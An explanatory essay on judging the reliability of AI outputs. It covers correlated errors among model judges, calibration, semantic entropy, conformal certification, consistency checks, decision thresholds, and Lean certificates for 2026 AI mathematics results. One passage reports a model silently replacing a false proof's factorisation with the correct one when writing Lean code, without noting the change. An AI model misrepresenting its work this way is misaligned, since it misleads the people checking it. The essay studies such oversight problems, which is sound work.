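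Three judges give only three pairwise agreement rates, all of which are needed to estimate the three error rates, so none are left to test the assumption that the judges err independently. A fourth judge would give six agreement rates for four unknowns, so shared errors might show up as a poor fit. But if the four judges were equally accurate, every pair would agree equally often, and the fit would look perfect however many errors they shared. Whether these methods suit AI systems therefore depends on how often different systems make the same mistakes.

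### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models would probably exceed the random rate even if they had no special tendency to err alike, because a wrong option that seems plausible to one model may seem plausible to any test-taker. But a shared error is just as harmful to someone who relies on agreement between models, whatever its cause.

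Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and size. If that trend continued, better models would be worse checks on each other, but the models they tested are now well behind the best.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds even more overlap in one legal system. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Reaching either of the higher figures would have required an answer key to show which model to trust.

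Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts a number on what shared errors cost. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli calculated the correlation between each pair of models' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide, and converted the average, 0.391, into an equivalent number of independent voters:

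effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Using models from different companies barely helped, because their average correlation was 0.389, compared with about 0.44 for models from the same company. Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes independence, scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a simple majority vote.

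Kohli chose a third of the items from those people disagreed on most, where the "right" answer may just be the most common opinion. But the nine models still amounted to only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and to 1.99 on a separate set of 1,000 comparisons with fixed answers.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, also provides evidence that models' errors differ. Models from four developers solved each problem separately, and their vote picked a correct solution from 12 candidates for 56.7% of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. A majority vote among the 12 candidates, all written by one model, was correct for 36.7%. Liu's explanation is that models that reach the right answer agree with each other, while those that get it wrong tend to give different answers. All four models never agreed on the same wrong answer in the 2024 or 2025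 competition, although with 60 problems the true rate could be as high as 5% by the 3/n rule. They did so on 3.0% of graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of questions on a broad test with ten options per question. The rate on one set of olympiad problems was 4.0%, higher than in science, although Liu describes it as near zero in mathematics.

The number of possible answers probably explains part of the contrast. The competition answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two models that are both wrong can easily give different numbers. A question with four options has only three wrong answers. When models judge whether an output is acceptable, there is only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

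*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tests newer models on this last kind of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked other systems' work against written criteria, and the overlap between their errors averaged only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examines translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. It identifies 150 passages that at least one of four models got badly wrong, and in 132 of them only one model's translation was judged to have a major error. But the study assessed only 278 of the 600 translations of those passages, so it may have missed some shared errors.

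These percentages don't all measure the same thing. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 of 100 questions, both wrong on ten of them, and give the same wrong answer on six. By Kim and colleagues' measure, the models agree on 60% of the questions that both get wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides the six by the 30 questions that at least one model gets wrong, which gives 20%. A low overlap doesn't prove that the models err independently. If two models each err on 10% of items independently, only about 5% of the items that either gets wrong will be wrong for both. If the overlap of 16% to 21% is this kind of share, it could be several times what independence would produce, depending on how often each model errs.

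### Using one model to check another

A second model can find errors that the first one missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by one model, reportedly Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while pairing one of those reviews with one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than the same-model reviewer. Song also discarded one set of same-model reviews because most of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, and he could not verify the remaining same-model records.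 Even if the reported results are accurate, the mixed pair missed 43% of the planted errors.

It is reasonable, then, to use a second model to flag outputs for a person to review, but much riskier to treat its approval as evidence that an output is right. When Kim and colleagues scored models by whether their answers matched those of a judging model, models less accurate than the judge consistently scored too high, especially those from the same developer as the judge, because shared mistakes counted as correct. In a small exploratory test, Ding (2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*) found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

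A tester can correct for a judge's mistakes after measuring them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with a set of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled, treating the human labels as the truth. Suppose that on this set the judge passes 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, which means that its catch rate, the share of wrong outputs it rejects, is 40%. If it then passes 88% of a system's live outputs, a naive reading gives an error rate of 12%. The corrected figure is:

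share right = (0.88 − 0.60) ÷ (0.95 − 0.60) = 80%

The true error rate is therefore 20%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise combines a few expert labels with many cheap labels from a judge.

The correction holds only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on the live outputs as on the labelled ones. Suppose the bank or hospital switches to another system that is also wrong 20% of the time but makes more of the mistakes that the judge misses, so the judge passes 80% of its wrong answers. The judge now passes 92% of all outputs, and the old correction gives an error rate of 8.6% instead of 20%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates cannot in general be carried over from one system to another, and recommends auditing a random sample of the new system's outputs. Experts need to score some outputs that the judge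 passed and some that it rejected. If no expert can score even a sample, the user can report how often the two models disagree but has no basis for converting this into an error rate.

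## How far can one particular output be trusted?

If a hospital's software is wrong on 2% of scans, a doctor cannot tell from that figure whether one particular result is wrong. To judge that result better, she needs a signal that tends to differ between right and wrong outputs, such as the software's stated confidence or the agreement among repeated answers. She can then use the error rate of outputs with a similar signal instead of the overall rate.

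### Calibration

A system is calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. The confidence figure may come from the probabilities a language model assigns to its tokens, or the model may write a percentage.

To test calibration, an evaluator takes outputs whose right answers are known, groups them by confidence and works out the share of right answers in each group. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, uses groups 5 percentage points wide. Suppose a hospital tests its software on 1,000 past diagnoses:

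| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| 80% | 300 | 216 | 72% |
| 95% | 600 | 516 | 86% |

The software is overconfident, especially when its stated confidence is highest. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the size of each group, is 8 percentage points. The hospital can correct for the gap by reading "95%" as 86%, as long as future patients resemble these 1,000.

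High-confidence answers matter most when the stakes are high, but their calibration is the hardest to test. If a system's 90% answers really are right 90% of the time, a sample of 100 could show accuracy anywhere from about 84% to 96%. Telling 99% from 98% takes roughly a thousand answers at that level of confidence. Good overall calibration can also hide differences between groups of patients. If the 90% answers are right for 95% of men and 85% of women, in equal numbers, overall accuracy is still 90%, so the test won't reveal the difference.

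A calibrated system may still not help users decide which outputs to doubt. Software that was right on 79% of diagnoses and attached "79%" to every one would be perfectly calibrated, but a doctor could not use that figure to tell which diagnoses were more likely to be wrong. For that, confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) finds that the average log-probability of an answer's tokens separates right from wrong answers with a score of 0.73 to 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even at 0.86, a randomly chosen wrong answer will have a higher average log-probability than a randomly chosen right one about one time in seven.

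### Agreement among repeated answers

Someone who can't see a model's token probabilities can ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. Counting different wordings would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by comparing meanings. They were looking for what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model might answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, in one run and KRAS G12D in the next. The method works as follows:

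1. Sample several answers to the question. The main experiments used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, according to a language model or a smaller program that detects implication.
3. Calculate the entropy, a measure of spread, from the share of answers in each cluster.

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first cluster, and so on. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split into clusters of seven, two and one, it is 0.80, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30.

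Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy scored an average of 0.790 at separating wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the wording. The models, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now several generations old.

The result depends on how finely the program distinguishes meanings. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a television service, where some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. The program put these in different clusters and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. Longer texts are even harder to compare, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. The researchers therefore split each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to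 those questions.

Later work mostly keeps the basic idea. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes the method as highly competitive but compute-intensive, and offers a less demanding way to estimate the entropy. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) measures whether a model's answer stays the same in different contexts, which could reveal answers that are stable when the same prompt is rerun but change with the surrounding text.

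All these methods miss the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, which a model repeats in every run. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes that semantic entropy depends only on the model's distribution of outputs. If a model gives the same answer in every run, the entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong.

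Some descriptions of the method claim too much. *HalluScan* (2026) treats low entropy as a sign of "factual grounding", and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* considers the method ready for use as a clinical safety gate. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 medical questions wrong and repeats 40 of those errors in every run. A gate that rejected the other 60 errors along with 140 right answers would let through 800 answers, 5% of them wrong, which is half the original error rate. A stricter gate would reject more right answers but none of the remaining errors, because the model repeats them in every run.

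### Reading off a reliability level

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, a preprint, combines repeated sampling with a set of cases whose acceptable answers are known. The method needs no access to the model's internal workings:

1. Choose n calibration questions and ask the system each one K times. The main experiments used K = 10.
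2. For each question, group the answers that mean the same and rank the groups from most to least frequent.
3. Score each question by the rank of its first acceptable answer. The score is 1 if the most frequent answer is acceptable, 2 if only the runner-up is, and infinity if no acceptable answer appeared.
4. Divide the number of questions that score 1 by n + 1.

The result is the system's *reliability level* on that task. GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on primary-school maths problems, 83.4% on general-knowledge questions and 69.9% on programming tasks. The maths figure corresponds to 474 acceptable top answers out of 500 (474 ÷ 501 = 94.6%). A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, reached 89.8% in maths and 66.5% in general knowledge.

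The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about how the system errs. It assumes only that the new question and the n calibration questions are exchangeable, meaning that each of the n + 1 questions was equally likely to be the new one. If the system's top answer is acceptable on m of these questions, the chance that it is acceptable on the new one is m ÷ (n + 1). The calibration set contains m questions with acceptable answers, or m − 1 if the new question is one of the m. The reliability level therefore never exceeds that chance and falls short of it by at most 1/(n + 1), which is less than 0.002 for n = 500.

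This guarantee is narrower than it may seem, because the chance m ÷ (n + 1) is specific to one batch of questions, and another batch would contain more or fewer that the system can answer. With 500 questions and an accuracy of about 95%, luck typically moves the result by about one percentage point, five times the gap of 0.002. Nearly half of all possible calibration sets would give a reliability level above the system's true long-run accuracy. When Mouzouni divided the maths problems at random 100 times, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the test half had a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

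The difference is largest for small samples. A system with 99 acceptable top answers out of 99 gets a reliability level of 99%. But by the 3/n rule, the same record only supports 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. Anyone who needs assurance about the long-run error rate should use that kind of bound.

#### Offering several answers

If the top answer isn't reliable enough, the method can offer a set of answers. For a 90% target, it sorts the 500 calibration scores from lowest to highest and takes the 451st, because 0.9 × 501 rounds up to 451. If that score is 2, users see the two most frequent answers to each question. This may help a doctor who can test for two diseases, but on a yes-or-no question, a set of two answers always includes the right one and doesn't help her choose between them.

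With GPT-4.1, the sets missed the 90% target on three of five benchmarks. They contained an acceptable answer for 83.8% of general-knowledge questions, 79.2% of film recommendations and 70.7% of programming tasks. Mouzouni attributes the misses to questions on which no sample was right. If there are enough of these, the theory requires an infinitely large set, but the software can include only sampled answers. The paper also reports 98.0% for GPT-4.1 on general knowledge, apparently with the same settings, and doesn't explain the difference.

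#### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee holds only if live cases resemble the calibration cases. Suppose 90% of the calibration cases are easy and the system is right on 99% of them, while the other 10% are hard and it is right on 55%. Its overall accuracy is 94.6%. If hard cases later make up 30% of the workload, its accuracy falls to 85.8%, although the system hasn't changed. Someone who knows how the mix has shifted can give the hard calibration cases more weight. An update to the model also breaks the guarantee until someone repeats the calibration.

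Someone also has to know which answers are acceptable. Mouzouni suggests that a person could check 50 to 100 top answers, spending seconds on each. That is plausible for school maths, but less so for a diagnosis that needs a biopsy. An answer key can also be incomplete, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a system can then fail an exact-match test despite giving a valid answer.

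A reliability figure is weaker evidence when a model grades the answers. GPT-4.1's highest reliability level, 96.8%, was on free-text questions designed to test truthfulness, where GPT-4.1 itself graded the answers. Such grading can be lenient. On the programming tasks, GPT-4.1 approved 91.5% of its first solutions when it read them without running them, but only 64.6% passed the tests.

Finally, the guarantee holds on average over cases. In the example with easy and hard cases, the system is 94.6% accurate overall, but a patient with a hard case has a 45% chance of getting a wrong answer. The reliability level is the same for every output, so it doesn't help a doctor decide which ones to doubt. A hospital could get a more specific estimate for each patient by calculating accuracy separately for calibration cases where all ten samples agreed, where eight or nine agreed, and so on. This would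 be a calibration test that uses agreement as the confidence figure, and each group would need enough cases of its own.

### Consistency checks when nobody knows the answer

If nobody can supply acceptable answers even for a calibration set, an evaluator can still test whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a system gives an event a probability of 0.70 and its negation 0.45. The two should add up to 1 but add up to 1.15, so at least one is off by 0.075 or more. If the system had answered 0.70 and 0.30, the check would have found no error, even if the true probabilities were 0.20 and 0.80.

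Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed this idea for systems that may be better than any human judge. The evaluator finds inputs that are related in a way that forces a relation between their right answers, whatever those answers are. If the system's answers break that relation, at least one of them must be wrong, although the check doesn't identify which. The researchers tried several such rules:

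| System | Rule | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human | Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns does not change who is winning | The evaluation changed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of 200,000 positions |
| GPT-4 | The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 | The sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of 175 pairs |
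| GPT-4 | Rewording a question does not change the forecast | Forecasts differed by more than 0.2 on 12.5% of 104 questions |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | A worse criminal record does not help a suspect get bail | The model refused bail but granted it with a worse record for 78 of 1,560 suspects |
| A model that predicts human-rights rulings | Rewording one fact does not change the ruling | Half of the "no violation" predictions flipped when the reworded fact was the one the model weighted most |

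Random variation explained little of this in the forecasts. When GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were asked identical questions four times, variation in each model's answers accounted for less than 20% of the large violations. GPT-4 also failed 58.8% of tests of Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). That figure isn't comparable with those in the table because a difference of only 0.04 between the two products counted as a large violation.

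The failure rate also depends on how one searches for failures. For the chess program, a search that targeted failures found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. A low failure rate on random cases is therefore weak evidence about cases chosen to mislead the system.

Similar checks suit hospitals and banks because the checks don't require knowing what happened to the patient or borrower. A patient's risk of dying within 30 days can't exceed the risk of dying within 90 days, so a model that gives 12% for 30 days and 9% for 90 days has made an error. Likewise, a borrower's risk of default within one year can't exceed the risk within five.

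#### Do consistent systems make better forecasts?

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster would pay $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, and $0.45 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader can sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.15, pay out $1 whatever happens, and keep $0.15. The researchers used a more elaborate version of this bet and counted a failure when the guaranteed profit was at least as large as if the forecaster had given the two outcomes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed this check on 58% of questions from prediction markets and 52% of questions based on news articles.

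The outcomes of these questions were known, but the events came after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The most informative check was whether P(A) × P(B given A) equalled the probability that both A and B would happen. The size of the violations correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions, meaning that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters with larger violations tended to be slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that part of the correlation arises because better models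 are both more consistent and more accurate.

A correlation across forecasters is weak evidence about any single forecast. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation check and the rewording check but is useless. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to make them consistent on chosen checks, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate.

Newer models do better on some checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models scored very well on two simple checks that compare the probabilities of different outcomes of a single event. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) still found inconsistencies when GPT-5.1, with access to news searches, answered related questions separately. They trained a smaller model to reconcile each group of forecasts using GPT-5.1's written reasoning. This reduced inconsistency by 82–90%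 and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with only 2.7% when the smaller model didn't have the reasoning.

The alternatives that Yuan and colleagues tried show that outputs can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. A language model without the special training removed every measured violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. Passing a consistency check is therefore only a reason not to reject an output yet, although failing one proves that there is an error somewhere.

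### When to rely on an output

Whether an output is reliable enough depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that relying on a right output gains G, relying on a wrong one loses L, and the fallback, such as sending the case to a specialist, is worth zero. If the output has a probability p of being wrong, relying on it is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. This is above zero when:

p < G ÷ (G + L)

If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, any output that is more likely right than wrong is worth relying on. If an error does 99 times as much harm (L = 99G), the probability of error has to be below 1%. A system with a 94.6% reliability level is wrong about 5.4% of the time, so relying on all its top answers is worthwhile only if an error does less than about 17 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

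*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes giving models the same rule as an instruction in tests. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above t. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and for t = 0.99 it would be 99. The paper says the penalty would ideally reflect likely real-world harm, but that this harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A hospital knows its application better than a test designer, but its patients bear most of L and may value it differently from the hospital.

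An output must be more reliable to be worth using when there is a useful alternative, such as a specialist's opinion. Suppose p is the probability that the output is wrong, G is the gain from relying on it if it is right, L is the loss if it is wrong, and F is the value of the specialist's opinion. Relying on the output is the better choice only when p is below (G − F) ÷ (G + L). If L = 99G, the limit is 1% with no alternative and 0.5% when the specialist's opinion is worth half of G.

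#### Abstaining on doubtful outputs

A user who sets aside the most doubtful outputs lowers the error rate among the rest. Farquhar and colleagues call the accuracy of the remaining answers "rejection accuracy". Suppose a hospital has 1,000 outputs and knows the error rate at each confidence level. Of the 700 high-confidence outputs, 7 are wrong (1%), as are 20 of the 200 medium-confidence outputs (10%) and 50 of the 100 low-confidence outputs (50%). The last column assumes that an error does 32 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

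| Outputs kept | Number kept | Wrong | Error rate among those kept | Right outputs given up | Total value if L = 32G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 77 | 7.7% | 0 | −1,541G |
| High and medium confidence | 900 | 27 | 3.0% | 50 | +9G |
| High confidence only | 700 | 7 | 1.0% | 230 | +469G |

With L = 32G, the limit on p is 1 ÷ 33, or about 3.03%. The medium-confidence outputs exceed it, with an error rate of 10%, and sending them to the specialist raises the total value from 9G to 469G. A manager who checked only the combined error rate of the high- and medium-confidence outputs might keep both groups, because that rate is 3.0%, just below the limit. The hospital should therefore apply the limit to each group separately, using the finest groups for which it has enough evidence.

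Letting a model decide whether to answer or abstain is risky. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, when Google's Gemma 27B decided for itself, it was more likely to abstain than to answer only when its confidence fell below 38.6%. When the researchers gave it a threshold to use, it put too little weight on its own confidence.

Developers can train a model to abstain by penalising wrong answers, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that each fixed penalty produces only one confidence threshold for answering. A hospital that uses one model for both appointment letters and drug doses needs very different thresholds for each. It can apply both outside the model, to a confidence score whose calibration it has tested.

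For drug doses, the limit might be a 1% error rate. By the 3/n rule, the hospital would need about 300 high-confidence outputs with no errors to support that. The hospital may find that no threshold is strict enough. If 3% of the answers are wrong even when every sample agrees, agreement can't identify a group with a lower error rate. The hospital then has to send every dose to a pharmacist or find a check that doesn't rely on the model agreeing with itself.

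## Can something easier to check stand in for the answer?

Some answers are hard to find but come with a by-product that is easy to check, called a certificate. Suppose a system claims that 1,000,009 is not a prime number. Someone who tests this by dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5 and so on) needs 62 divisions to find one that leaves no remainder. If the system also supplies the factors 293 and 3,413, a single multiplication proves the claim. The difference in effort grows with the size of the numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to recover them from the product.

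With a certificate, it doesn't matter how the system found its answer. Anyone can check that 293 × 3,413 = 1,000,009, even if the system that found those factors is secret, unreliable or impossible to rerun. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook argues that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if its users can identify the other 10%. He mentions certificates for prime numbers, equations and optimisation problems.

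A hospital might ask for the smallest number of nurses who can cover a ward's 60 weekly shifts if each works five. A roster with 12 nurses proves that 12 are enough, and 11 are too few because they could cover only 55 shifts. A manager can check both facts without knowing how the software built the roster, but neither shows whether the ward needs 60 shifts. A certificate like this proves the answer to the question as written, which may not be the question the hospital meant to ask.

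### What a proof assistant checks

A formal proof is a kind of certificate for a mathematical theorem. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step in a language with exact rules, and a program called a proof assistant checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. AI companies have used a proof assistant called Lean for most of the recent cases. If an AI system writes a faulty proof, Lean rejects it.

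Lean's users still have to trust the kernel, the small part of the program that makes the final check. Cook concedes that a kernel could have a bug, but a wrong result would get through only if its faulty proof happened to exploit that unknown bug. Running a second, independent checker reduces the risk further. Users also have to accept the axioms, the statements that Lean takes as true without proof. Most proofs need only three standard ones, but an author can add others, or use the keyword "sorry" to skip a step. Lean can list every axiom and gap that a theorem depends on.

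Cook thinks it is far more likely that someone has proved the wrong thing. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a dosing program never exceeds the maximum dose for any patient who weighs more than 0 kg, but types "less than" instead of "more than". The theorem now covers only patients with a negative weight. No such patients exist, so the theorem is true whatever the program does, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Cook found a realistic version of this problem in collision-avoidance software for Amazon's drones. The formally verified software was guaranteed to work only under idealised assumptions, such as two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and at exactly the same altitude.

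A person therefore has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, but not the proof. In the Lean project's public benchmark for AI systems, for example, problem statements are carefully reviewed before they are added, and a program checks the submitted solutions. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier batch of OpenAI results in which anyone checking the translation had to read 12 statements instead of 249 pages.

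### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, written by an unreleased model. The model wrote them during an evaluation in which it attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites OpenAI's repository. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that results without a Lean proof may contain errors.

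OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs, as thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI*.

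Those 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the batch. That figure counts only the problems found immediately, so it is not an error rate. A more useful figure would be the share of finished-looking proofs that failed when OpenAI tried to formalise them. If OpenAI had chosen those manuscripts at random, that share would also estimate the failure rate among the rest.

Outside review has covered only a small part of the batch. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release,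 but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group did not endorse the findings.

The result with the most outside scrutiny concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis puts all the non-trivial zeros on the line with real part 1/2. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims the weaker result that none has a real part above 7/8, and another claims only a limit of 11/12. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) says that human experts have unpacked the proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) is more cautious. On 22 October, Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech said he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, but he and others were still reviewing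 it. The proof draws on techniques Dunn helped to develop, so he knows the subject well but also has a stake in the proof.

A certificate is useful only to people who can see it. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The company said it had finished a Lean formalisation, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private, so outsiders have only its word that the proof is correct. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mathematical advisers called for the details to be released immediately.

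### A correct theorem with an unchecked paper

A Lean proof establishes the theorem stated in the Lean file. It may be no evidence that an accompanying paper in English is correct, even if the same system wrote both. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a false proof of it. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), with no note of the change. Lean accepted the result, but the written proof was still wrong.

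They found similar mismatches in the solution that OpenAI published in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper needs control over four extra derivatives (successive rates of change) of an input function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker and does not establish the paper's estimate. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

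How much this matters depends on what a reader wants to use. An engineer who needs only the final theorem can rely on the Lean proof, once experts have confirmed that the theorem is stated correctly. A mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's four-derivative estimate would still have to check that part by hand, which may take a long time. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof but had struggled to learn anything from its 166 pages.

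Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem for every case, so no translator from English into Lean can be faithful every time. The result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent an expert from comparing one paper with one Lean file.

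In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. He published it without a paper, as 17 million lines of Lean, which is more than anyone could read. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it the next day and found every step valid. It adds that the proof could be wrong only if all those programs had bugs at once. But International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that experts also have to rule out a wrong statement of the hypothesis or a hidden assumption. They can do so because the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state.

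### Sources, steps and critics

A diagnosis, a credit decision or a summary of evidence can't be formally proved, because no set of axioms determines, for example, whether a patient has cancer. But a system can produce something weaker than a proof alongside its output that still makes the output easier to check.

The most useful stand-in is a source that the reader can open. If a legal memo cites a case, a clerk can look up whether the case exists and contains the quoted passage. That check is independent, but it doesn't show whether the memo left out a later case that overruled the first, or whether the cited court was right. Citations can also fail the check itself. For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Zhang and Liang had people examine answers from four AI search engines. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and about a quarter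 of the citations did not support the sentence they accompanied. Those products are now old, but the study shows why someone has to open a link before it counts as evidence.

When an argument is split into steps, a reviewer can judge them one at a time. For example, a bank's reviewer could check that a model took the right income from a payslip, subtracted the right debts and applied the right limit. However, missed errors add up in long arguments. If a reviewer misses an error in 1% of steps, independently, the chance that all 20 steps of an argument are right is about 82%. The reviewer also sees only the steps on the page, and may overlook a debt that the model never mentioned.

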